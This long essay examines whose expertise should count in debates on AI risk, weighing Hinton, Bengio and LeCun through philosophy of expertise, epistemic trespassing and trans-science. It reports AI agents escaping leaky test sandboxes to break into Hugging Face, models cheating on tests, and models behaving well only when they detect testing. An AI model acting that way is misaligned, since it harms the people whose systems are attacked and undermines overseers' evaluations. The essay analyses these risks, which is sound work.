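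Bengio relies more on his technical work, which has supported both hope and alarm. In January 2026 he said his research at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*. By September he was writing, in the introduction to *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), that recent security incidents had given "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. These positions are compatible because he thinks a solution exists but now expects things to go wrong sooner than he did before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

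LeCun makes the most technical argument of the three. He says that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are very limited and can't lead to human-like intelligence. He wants to replace them with systems that build an internal picture of the physical world and predict what will happen in it. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many separate areas, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

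The split extends beyond these three. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has warned about losing control of AI for more than a decade. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Making something without understanding it

The argument from technical knowledge assumes that people understand what they make. This is largely true of bridge engineers, who choose each beam and can calculate how much weight it will carry. But nobody chooses the billions of numbers inside an AI model. Developers write a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the model's answers improve, then test the model to find out what it can do.

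Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, describe such systems as "grown". Company heads say much the same. Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI developers don't understand how their own creations work.

Builders can know useful things about what they make without fully understanding how it works. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive. They knew which conditions spoiled a batch, so people were right to ask them about beer. But they had learned this from many similar batches, and that experience would have been a poor guide to a process unlike any they had tried. AI researchers likewise know most about models like those they have already trained, while the warnings about extinction are mostly about far more capable systems.

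Builders can also speak with authority about what their field can't yet do. Bengio says that AI companies don't really know how to deal with "the misalignment problem", by which he means AI systems that do things that are bad for people. Few people are better placed to make that technical judgement. It's a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 0.1%.

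### Choosing between Hinton and LeCun

A layperson can try to settle a dispute between experts by studying the question or by studying the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that Goldman and his successors chose to study the experts, because training gives experts a large advantage on the question itself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests, and track records.

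Laypeople have trouble using Goldman's first kind of evidence, the experts' arguments, because many of the premises are "esoteric", his term for claims that only specialists can check. LeCun's claim that language models can't lead to human-like intelligence is one example. Other premises are easier to check, such as LeCun's statement to the Seoul audience that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. That statement doesn't answer Hinton, who is worried about the next ten years.

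LeCun also says the agents that broke into Hugging Face "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blames "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. LeCun may mean that they were pursuing the goal of their test by whatever means they could find, but that is very close to what worries Bengio. They mainly disagree about whether engineers can keep building sandboxes that hold as the agents get better at escaping. A layperson can identify this disagreement but probably can't settle it.

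Goldman adds that a layperson can watch a debate and notice whether one side keeps answering objections and the other can't. He warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone debates well. Hinton and LeCun have mostly made their recent statements in separate interviews, where neither has to answer the other.

As for agreement from other experts, two of the three Turing Award winners are worried and one isn't. Surveys cover far more researchers than this, but Goldman's warning about counting experts applies to any number of them. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Suppose that H is the claim that AI seriously threatens humanity, and that X and Y stand for two experts believing it. Goldman's argument uses the following equation:

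$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The left side measures how strongly the two experts' agreement supports H. The last fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, this fraction equals one and the second opinion adds nothing.

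For example, a senator might start out thinking that H is 10% likely, and that Hinton is three times as likely to believe H if it's true as if it's false. Hearing that Hinton believes H should raise the senator's estimate to 25%. If Bengio is equally reliable and made up his mind independently, hearing that he agrees should raise it to 50%. If Bengio would have agreed with Hinton whether or not H was true, it should stay at 25%.

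The truth is probably between these extremes, with Bengio's agreement favouring Hinton slightly. Both men became more worried after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they were reacting to the same event. But Goldman says a second expert's agreement counts if that expert looked hard for flaws in the first one's reasons, as Bengio very likely did. When LeCun complains about effective altruism, he is in effect accusing worried researchers of copying one another. That may be true of some younger employees of AI companies, but Hinton and Bengio were eminent scientists before the movement existed.

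Credentials don't help much in choosing between Hinton and LeCun on the chance of human extinction. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and LeCun doesn't, but they shared the Turing Award and both have led research at large companies. Their prizes recognise their work on neural networks, not their judgment about extinction.

Conflicts of interest are a slightly smaller concern for Hinton than for LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. LeCun runs a new company, AMI Labs, and promotes his own alternative to language models, so he has reason to think poorly of language models and to oppose rules that would burden newcomers. But he held similar views before he founded the company, so this isn't a strong reason to discount them.

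Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Nobody, however, would be left to check a correct prediction of extinction. Ten uneventful years wouldn't refute Hinton either, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance gives survival a 90% chance.

Predictions about smaller events are more useful. After the Hugging Face attack, Bengio said, "People like me have been expecting this for a long time." This counts in his favour, though it's easier to predict that AI agents will someday escape than to say when, or how much damage they will do. Hinton and LeCun haven't made many precise predictions about dangerous incidents. If they had, their track records would distinguish between them better than anything else on Goldman's list.

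### When only experts can check experts

Some fields are harder than others for outsiders to judge. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* points out that a driver needs no knowledge of engines to see that a mechanic has fixed the car. Particle physics has no such simple test, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has neither a test outsiders can use nor a link to another field that has one. In such a field, only experts can tell who the experts are. His main examples are morality and art.

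Anyone can see that a chatbot answers questions, which is a good reason to believe that the people who made it know how to make chatbots. It would also be a reason to trust them about the risk of human extinction from AI if building a chatbot required being right about that risk, as building a reactor requires being right about physics. But neural networks work equally well for Hinton and LeCun, who hold opposite views on extinction.

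The question of extinction may not be completely isolated, because escapes and other incidents give outsiders something to check. Nguyen's suggested term for a field that is nearly an island, "cognitive swamp," seems to fit.

Nguyen describes two dangers in such places. The first is that people choose experts who share their mistakes, and the experts then reinforce those mistakes. A senator who already finds AI frightening will probably think Hinton is wise, while one who finds the fear silly will prefer LeCun, and each will come away more confident. This can happen even to honest people who try hard to get it right. The second danger is that opponents can't agree on a judge. Nguyen says that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist but still trust different economists. Similarly, everyone agrees that Hinton and LeCun are AI researchers, but that hasn't settled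 their dispute.

### Disagreeing about the size of a risk

Defenders of the builders' authority can reply that experts who disagree about how large a risk is can still be authorities on whether it exists. If one doctor puts a patient's chance of a stroke at 5% and another puts it at 20%, both think the patient should take the risk seriously.

This reply works well for some dangers. LeCun himself says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and his comparison with jets depends on someone setting safety standards. He and Bengio therefore agree that badly contained AI agents can break into other people's computers and that developers need to prevent it. Governments have good reason to believe builders who agree on this despite disagreeing about so much else.

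The reply works less well for extinction, because LeCun rejects the risk altogether and says that AI taking over the world is science fiction. Defenders might answer that a government doesn't have to decide who is right. Averaging Hinton's 10% with an estimate of zero from LeCun gives 5%, and nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. But averaging makes sense only if both men are reliable judges of the chance of extinction, and their skill at building neural networks doesn't establish that.

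## The case that AI researchers are judging outside their field

Hinton and LeCun could both be outsiders on the question of extinction, despite their skill at building neural networks. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, explains why that would matter. He opens with Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold, and companies that made vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign to promote them. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and carelessness.

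Pauling knew more chemistry than his medical critics, but finding out whether patients get better requires clinical trials. He kept making confident judgements after moving from a field where he was competent to one where he wasn't.

### Fields, experts and hybridized questions

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be far narrower than a university subject. AI research therefore contains many fields. One includes questions about how to speed up a model's attention step, and another includes questions about whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

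An expert in a field has enough evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Prizes and job titles don't make someone an expert in this sense. Experts can be wrong. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, though many of Newton's views were mistaken. An expert may also know that nobody can yet answer a question.

Answering a hybridized question requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, people need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can be hybridized even if only people in one field are working on it. If AI researchers were the only people discussing whether an AI could start a pandemic, the answer would still depend partly on virology.

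Suppose an AI researcher believes that AI will cause mass unemployment within five years. She knows that labour economists have evidence she hasn't seen and methods she can't use, so she knows she formed her belief without some of what a reliable answer requires. Ballantyne concludes that she has a reason to be less confident, unless she has a "defence", meaning a good reason to think the missing evidence and methods don't matter in this case.

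The researcher's reason for doubt is how she reached her belief, not direct evidence about the job market, so she may still turn out to be right. Ballantyne also doesn't think people must always collect all the evidence. A mechanic with a quick, reliable test for an engine fault can skip one that takes hours. But the researcher can't treat economics as an optional second test, because she knows her own field can't answer the question alone.

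Ballantyne objects to her holding confident opinions about employment, but not to her looking into it. She can learn enough economics to become an expert in both fields, as the philosopher Al Mele did with neuroscience when scientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. Or she can give confident answers only to narrower questions that her own field can settle.

### Three defences

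A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne says this himself about astrology. Astrologers have skills he lacks, but he has good reason to think those skills don't reveal anything.

Some AI researchers are similarly dismissive of the study of AI risk. Yampolskiy has collected the labels critics give it, including "pseudoscientific" and "crypto-religious". An AI developer who expects mass unemployment could dismiss economics too, arguing that evidence about looms and spreadsheets is useless for predicting the effects of a machine that may learn to do any job.

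Ballantyne thinks people seldom have good grounds for this defence, because dismissing a field is much easier than assessing it. Many philosophers have told him that a famous problem in his own specialty is a complete waste of time. Someone who studies a field closely enough to show that it's empty is no longer trespassing. The builder may well be right that looms are a poor guide to AI, but economists also know how firms decide whom to hire and what people do after losing a job, which is still relevant.

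Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive. Yampolskiy comes close to this when he writes that the possibility of someone deliberately building a malicious AI makes denial of the risk "scientifically unsound". But that possibility shows only that AI could do harm, not how likely or how bad the harm would be. Ballantyne advises anyone who thinks they have conclusive evidence to ask why the discussion is still going on. People sometimes keep arguing about things that science has settled, but Hinton and LeCun know much the same technical facts and still disagree about the risk of extinction, so those facts probably don't settle the question.

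Ballantyne expects trespassers to rely most often on a third defence, that their skills transfer to the new field. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for instance, doesn't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. An AI researcher might similarly think that anyone who understands statistics and exponential growth can interpret employment figures.

Even if she is right about her skills, she still has to know the evidence and have some way to tell that her skills have transferred. Ballantyne imagines a classical pianist who has never studied jazz but claims to play like Oscar Peterson. We would ask to hear him play, and we should likewise ask the AI researcher for her record of predictions about employment. Ballantyne's doubts rest largely on psychology experiments in which small changes of setting often stop people from applying what they know.

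General rules of good thinking don't help much without knowledge of the subject. Outsiders know they should consider alternative explanations, but they may not be able to think of any. If firms hire fewer young programmers after a new coding tool comes out, an AI researcher may blame the tool. A labour economist would also check interest rates and whether the firms had hired too many people a few years earlier.

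People who make such mistakes may not notice them. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts are misled when a problem in another field looks familiar but has different causes, because they then apply reasoning that works well in their own field. AI researchers are used to seeing test scores rise steadily as they add computing power, and could easily assume that businesses will adopt AI just as steadily.

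In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are less strict than Ballantyne. They argue that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they add that outsiders must know when to defer and to whom, and must take the experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. A builder who knows where labour economists disagree, and why, comes much closer to this standard than one who has found a single paper supporting his view.

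### A warning about office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Judging this claim requires expertise from more than one field, and it is easiest to do one part at a time.

One part is whether AI systems will be able to do the work of junior lawyers, analysts and programmers within that time. Amodei has led AI research at two companies and sees results before the public does, so he is about as well placed as anyone to answer. But even this question about capability isn't purely technical, because AI researchers mostly measure performance on separate tasks, and a job is more than a collection of tasks. A law firm's partners know better than he does how much of a trainee's day goes on chasing missing documents or calming an anxious client.

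Firms must also decide to use the systems. Economists and management researchers study how businesses adopt new technology, which can take a long time. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but many didn't rearrange their production around electric motors until the 1920s. AI needs no new buildings, so firms may adopt it much faster. They still have to consider who is liable for mistakes, whether clients will allow it, and how it will work with their existing software. AI companies hear about some of these obstacles from customers, but the engineers who train the models usually don't.

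How many jobs disappear after that depends on the demand for labour, which is a question for labour economists. If AI makes contracts cheaper to draft, clients may order more of them. Suppose that AI could do 80% of the junior work in an industry, but only half the firms used it within five years. With unchanged orders, the amount of work left for junior staff would fall by 40%. If lower prices then raised orders by a quarter at every firm, it would fall by only 25%:

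$$(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2) \times 1.25 = 0.75$$

These numbers are invented, and real labour markets are more complicated. AI builders' expertise is relevant to the 80%, but the answer depends just as much on how many firms use AI and how many more contracts their clients want.

The last part is policy. Amodei has suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue, which it could redistribute. Specialists in public finance can estimate how much this would raise and how companies would respond. Whether the payment is fair is a matter of values, on which Amodei has no more authority than a worker who has been laid off. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that expert opinions often contain values from outside the expert's field. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a similar point about the pandemic, that someone who can judge how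 a virus evolves will typically be unable to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs.

Experts can avoid some of this trouble by making conditional claims. Ballantyne treats a claim of the form "if another field shows that p, then q follows" as part of the expert's own field. Amodei could say that if firms replace junior staff as soon as software can do the work more cheaply, half of those jobs could disappear within five years. He would rely on his own knowledge for the timing and leave the behaviour of firms to economists.

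An AI researcher who says "If systems can do a junior analyst's work, then half of these jobs will disappear" is hedging about what systems can do, which researchers know most about, and asserting an effect on jobs, which they know least about. An economist would be better placed to make the claim about jobs. A researcher can safely say that if systems can do an analyst's work unaided, then a firm will be able to run a thousand copies at once, and an improvement to one copy can go to all the others. Economists need to know these facts because no earlier office worker could be copied.

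A conditional claim is less useful the less likely its condition is. A senator who hears five such claims still needs someone to say which conditions will probably hold. Journalists may also leave out the condition when they report the claim.

### The "wrong experts" argument

Yampolskiy's catalogue of people who doubt that AI is dangerous has an entry for "wrong experts". He says most AI researchers specialise in one branch of AI, such as computer vision or knowledge representation (ways of storing facts so that a program can reason with them). In his view, this doesn't make them experts in other branches, including AI safety. He compares them to software developers, who don't necessarily know about cybersecurity.

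In 2009 a panel of distinguished AI experts under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. It was also sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. If Yampolskiy is right, the panel members' achievements in AI gave their scepticism little extra weight. Field's finding that many AI experts were unfamiliar with basic ideas in safety research gives his argument some support.

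In *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort doubts about AI risk by the type of mistaken thinking they see in each, and answer them directly. Against Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, for example, they quote the reply that people are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. That reply would be reasonable even if Ng were the world's leading expert on AI safety. If someone is speaking outside their field, that is a reason to distrust their confidence, but it doesn't refute what they said.

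Yampolskiy isn't consistent about whose opinion counts. He describes a consensus, "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", that people should devote resources to making AI safe, and cites as evidence open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners. Many of the signatories presumably work in the same branches of AI as the researchers he considers the wrong experts. If a computer-vision researcher's doubts about AI risk carry no special weight, her signature on a letter about it shouldn't either.

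A consensus among AI safety researchers is also hard to rely on, because people who think AI is harmless are unlikely to spend their careers on making it safe. The field would probably contain mostly worried people whether or not they were right to worry. Safety researchers may know the arguments better than anyone else, but outsiders need to examine those arguments rather than just count the people who accept them.

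### The same argument against those who warn

Yampolskiy aims both of his surveys at people who dismiss the danger, but the "wrong experts" argument applies equally to people who raise the alarm. Hinton is an expert on neural networks, but when he says a superhuman system might design viruses, he is relying on virology, in which he is no more expert than LeCun. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, since he complains that complete outsiders comment freely on AI safety "on either side".

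Alignment researchers also make judgments outside their field. They know more than most builders about whether a system might pursue goals that nobody intended, but Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how well people guard laboratories and weapons. An alignment researcher who predicts mass unemployment is as far outside his field as an engineer who speeds up chips would be if he made the same prediction. Economists who reply to him are outside their field too if they confidently predict what AI will be unable to do.

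It's less clear how any of these people should adjust their estimates, because being less confident doesn't always mean giving a lower number. LeCun, whose estimate is near zero, and Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, would each have to move towards the middle if they admitted that they lacked important evidence. Hubinger's figure already leaves room for doubt. But somebody who thought that human extinction in any particular decade was a one-in-a-million event would say that Hubinger needs very strong evidence to get as high as 10%, and that without it he should move most of the way back down to one in a million. Ballantyne leaves open how far trespassers should adjust.

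*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering. It argues that the two sides should face different standards, because when a possible disaster is this large, the case for setting it aside has to be exceedingly strong, even if the people making the case are experts in AI. Ordinary risk management works the same way. An engineer who thinks a dam might fail needs much weaker evidence to justify an inspection than a colleague would need to justify cancelling it.

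That is a good argument about what governments should do, and it rebuts the claim that we can ignore the danger because Hinton isn't a virologist. But it doesn't make the warnings more reliable or support any particular estimate of the risk. It also works best for precautions with few downsides. A government considering a ban on training large models would need to know whether the risk was nearer 10% or one in a million.

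### What experts owe their listeners

Ballantyne's principle applies to people who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills. Pauling apparently never recognised this. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) wants to explain what is wrong with trespassing even when trespassers don't acknowledge doing it. He also thinks their expertise should be part of the explanation. He argues that they abuse their authority as experts and neglect how vulnerable novices are to it.

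Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, follows DiPaolo in comparing experts who speak outside their field with a relative who holds forth about politics. The relative may be an excellent engineer, but he causes little alarm because nobody listening thinks engineering has taught him about politics. But when Hinton appears on Newsnight, journalists ask him about extinction because he won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, and viewers can't see where his expertise ends.

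Ballantyne thinks trespassers have a problem even if they keep their opinions to themselves, because they hold beliefs they haven't earned. DiPaolo is more concerned with what they do to other people. On his account, it matters a good deal that Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, because this warned listeners that the figure didn't come from established science. Philip Ball's complaint that nobody asked Hubinger how he reached his number also looks more serious on this account, although the journalists are partly at fault.

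The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that experts who speak outside their field should say so when listeners may well take them to be speaking as experts. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, thinks this rule is too lenient for courts, where expert witnesses shouldn't make claims outside their field at all. The rule seems about right for interviews and speeches. Amodei could follow it by saying which part of his forecast about jobs came from his knowledge of AI and which part was his own guess about the economy. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 left its signatories no room for such a disclaimer.

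A disclaimer may not achieve much. If the head of an AI company says in an interview that he isn't an economist and then predicts 20% unemployment, most people will remember the 20% figure. Still, a senator who reads the full interview will know to consult an economist.

People can speak about another field without trespassing. Satta assumes that people who merely accept an expert's word aren't judging the matter for themselves. Watson gives the example of a family doctor who tells patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. The doctor isn't a virologist or an epidemiologist, but Watson thinks the doctor can reassure them without trespassing. An AI researcher would find it harder to do the same with economics. The doctor can pass on what specialists agree on, but economists don't agree about how AI will affect employment.

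Another of Watson's examples fits AI researchers better. A cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, which requires the patient to be well nourished. The haematologist in charge of the case knows that this patient can't absorb food properly and may choose another treatment, without claiming to be an expert on cancer. Similarly, if an economist's forecast assumes that AI can't complete a task that takes a person several days, an AI researcher who has watched a system do it can say that the assumption is wrong. The economist then has to revise the forecast, but the researcher has no special authority over what the new one should be.

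### Questions that no field owns

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, objects to the idea of trespassing in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion) because it suggests that somebody owns the subject. Ballantyne's examples of trespassers include Dawkins, whom philosophers of religion accuse of setting up straw men. Smith asks why those philosophers should own questions about religion, when clergy might know as much about the divine and sociologists might know more about religion's effects on society. The philosophers have discussed the subject with one another and cited one another's papers, but Smith doesn't think this gives them the right to keep others out.

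One could say the same about alignment researchers and the end of the world. They have discussed it for longer than almost anyone else, but that doesn't show that they are reliable about it. Smith's objection is more damaging to Yampolskiy, who treats AI safety researchers as the right experts, than to Ballantyne, who thinks expertise depends on evidence and skill, not on how long someone has worked on a subject. Perhaps nobody has enough evidence or skill to say how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In that case, builders who give an answer aren't overriding any experts, but they aren't experts on the question either.

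Somebody still has to think about new dangers. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields had unusual responsibilities when the coronavirus arrived. Outsiders should simply defer in a discussion of vaccinations, but conduct that would be irresponsible there may have been obligatory at the start of the pandemic. AI researchers can similarly argue that they noticed early on that systems were learning to cheat on tests, and that it would have been wrong to keep quiet until other disciplines took an interest.

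*Friend or Foe?* (2024) also argues that people working outside their own fields made some important discoveries possible. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger felt he had to justify publishing a book on biology in 1944, and it inspired several of the scientists who worked out the structure of DNA. But people remember Schrödinger partly because his book proved useful, and they have forgotten many other physicists who had ideas about biology. A bad guess about heredity also does little harm, because biologists can test it and discard it, whereas if a government reorganises its schools around a bad forecast about jobs, pupils can't get back the years they spent there.

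Ballantyne himself suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", but he suggests that people never do it alone. They can ask a colleague from the other field to test their answer, which he calls getting an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. If she thinks the answer sounds right, they have more reason to believe it.

Amodei could do this for his forecast about jobs, and perhaps he did, since Anthropic employs economists and has appointed others as advisers. But Ballantyne admits that trespassers may be unable to tell whether a colleague is representative of her field, and a company that chooses its own economists has the same difficulty. Getting an easement for a forecast of extinction is even harder. A virologist can check what Hinton says about viruses, and a specialist in nuclear weapons can check what others say about missiles, but neither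 can say whether 10% is a reasonable estimate of the total risk.

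## The case for dividing authority among experts and the public

Some people would divide authority among the people who build AI, other specialists and the public, because no single expert can vouch for every part of a forecast about AI. They hold that expertise cannot settle which risks are acceptable, so the people who would bear the risks, or their representatives, should decide.

Dividing authority conflicts with part of each of the other two positions, though it may sound like a compromise between them. Under this view, builders have no special say over whether a dangerous system is worth releasing, and a labour economist is not entitled to dismiss what builders know about how the system behaves.

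### Questions that research can't settle

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory while Americans were arguing about reactors. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he argued that many disputes depend on "trans-scientific" questions, which people can put to science but science can't answer. He thought the usual division of roles, in which scientists say what is possible and politicians say what is worth doing, left these questions out.

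One of his examples was radiation. In experiments at high doses, about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. Regulators at the time accepted a yearly dose for the public of around one two-hundredth of that. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, that smaller dose should raise the mutation rate by 0.5%. An experimenter would need about eight billion mice to check this directly at the usual 95% confidence level.

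Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at about one in ten million per reactor per year. They calculated this by listing the ways that components could fail and combining their known failure rates, but nobody could prove that the list was complete. Weinberg pointed out that measuring the rate directly was impractical, because even running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years would produce only one accident on average.

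People who test AI also need a very large number of tests to show that a failure is rare. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it helps with a pathogen less than once in a million requests, they would need about three million tests without a failure. Automation makes this much easier for them than for Weinberg's experimenter. But the tests also have to resemble the requests people will actually make, and extra tests don't help if the model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

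The chance that AI will cause human extinction is trans-scientific for the same reasons as the chance of the reactor accident. Nobody can repeat the next ten years a thousand times or prove that they have thought of every way extinction might happen. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the chance fits Weinberg's description.

Weinberg thought science also can't answer questions about particular people. President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis, and no social scientist could have told him. Some forecasts of AI disaster depend on a question of this kind, namely how one government would react to a rival's breakthrough in AI. Science can't answer questions of value either, because they are about what is worth having.

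A letter, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, to the journal that published Weinberg's article argued that he had mixed up questions that science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. This distinction affects how long builders' authority might stay limited. If interpretability research improves, builders may be able to say why a particular model cheated on a test, but they still won't be able to use that research to settle whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking.

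Weinberg thought scientists' one essential job in these debates was to say which questions science can't answer, but he admitted that they were bad at it. When two critics of the nuclear industry argued with most nuclear scientists over low doses of radiation, neither side would say that science couldn't answer the question. He therefore recommended hearings with cross-examination for these "trans-scientific" questions, because cross-examination forces scientists to be more honest about what they don't know. He didn't want lawyers to settle questions that experiments could answer.

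Engineers can sometimes make an unanswerable question matter less, and in such cases their skills are more useful than their forecasts. The argument about permitted radiation became much less important once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the old limit or less. Similarly, if a company tests its agents on machines with no physical connection to the internet, it matters less whether the agents would try to escape.

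### How much evidence is enough

A company with a new model has to decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that every judgement of this kind depends partly on values. He reasoned that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

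A simple calculation shows how this applies to releasing a model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* the cost of releasing it if it is, and *D* the cost of holding it back if it is safe. Releasing it has an expected cost of *pH*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p < \frac{D}{D + H}$$

Suppose testers put *p* at 2%, and everyone agrees that holding back a safe model would cost $10 million. The company thinks releasing a dangerous one would cost it $90 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Its threshold is 10/100, or 10%, so it releases the model. A regulator also counts the harm to hospitals that criminals could attack with the model's help, and puts the total at $1,990 million. Its threshold is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, so it would hold the model back.

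The company and the regulator agree about the evidence but disagree about whose losses to count, and the company's skill at building models doesn't make its answer better. Many people would also refuse to put a price on patients' lives, or would want a wide margin of safety beyond what the formula gives.

Rudner argued that the testers can't avoid value judgments by reporting the 2% and leaving the decision to others. To report that the probability is 2%, they must first accept the hypothesis that it is 2%, and so must decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed as it stood, but she defends his conclusion for people who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgments for fundamental practical reasons.

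The philosopher Heather Douglas found value judgements even earlier in the work. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which scientists gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A scientist who counts doubtful slides as cancer may overstate dioxin's danger and burden industry with needless rules, while one who counts them as healthy may leave people exposed. Industry sponsored the 1990s re-examination, which Maine then used to weaken its water quality standards.

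AI testers make similar choices. Suppose a model answers a question about a pathogen with three correct steps and two wrong ones. A tester has to record this as a success or a failure for the safeguards. A few hundred such decisions could move the estimate from 2% to 1% or 4%, and readers of the final report may never learn about them.

Douglas thinks values can help scientists decide how much evidence to demand, but can't replace evidence. For example, badly wanting a model to be safe doesn't give an engineer any evidence that it is.

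She also considers handing all such judgements to outside overseers. They would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, which scientists would resent. They would also miss dangers that only the scientists can see. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the project realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Hans Bethe, worked out that the chance was tiny.

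Douglas's argument challenges the simplest version of dividing authority, in which builders supply the facts and the public supplies the values. Builders make value judgements in producing the facts, before the public hears them. But the public can still influence those judgements. A company could publish its rule for doubtful answers before it runs the tests, and a legislature could set the level of risk at which a model may not be released. Builders would then apply standards that other people had been able to see and debate. Douglas expects such openness to help settle disputes, because people can find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about which mistakes are worse.

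### Who should take part

In 2002, Collins and Evans, the sociologists who studied how outsiders learn to talk like physicists, based a proposal about technical decisions on their work on expertise. They thought sociologists had shown convincingly why governments should listen to people without formal qualifications, but had given no reason to limit who should be heard. If the Cumbrian sheep farmers deserved a hearing on radioactive sheep, it was unclear why everybody else didn't.

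They answered by separating two phases of a decision. The technical phase is for people with relevant experience, whether or not they have certificates. The farmers and soil chemists belong in it, but a famous physicist who knows nothing about soil or sheep doesn't. All citizens, including experts, have an equal say in the political phase. In a dispute over an AI system that decides which patients a hospital sees first, nurses and the engineers who trained the system would both take part in the technical phase. Citizens would then decide, in the political phase, how long it is fair to make one patient wait for another's sake.

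In a later book, *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans proposed a committee of natural and social scientists, called "the Owls", to tell governments what specialists agree on and how firmly. A government could act against the consensus but couldn't misrepresent it. On AI, such a committee might now report that specialists firmly agree that badly contained agents can break into other people's computers. It might also report that they don't agree about the risk of human extinction, which a minister who had heard only Hinton or only LeCun might not know.

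The separation into phases is open to Douglas's objection, since people make value judgements in the technical phase too. But Collins and Evans don't need the phases to be completely separate, because they mainly want to stop experts from deciding political questions by presenting them as technical, and politicians from inventing technical findings that suit them.

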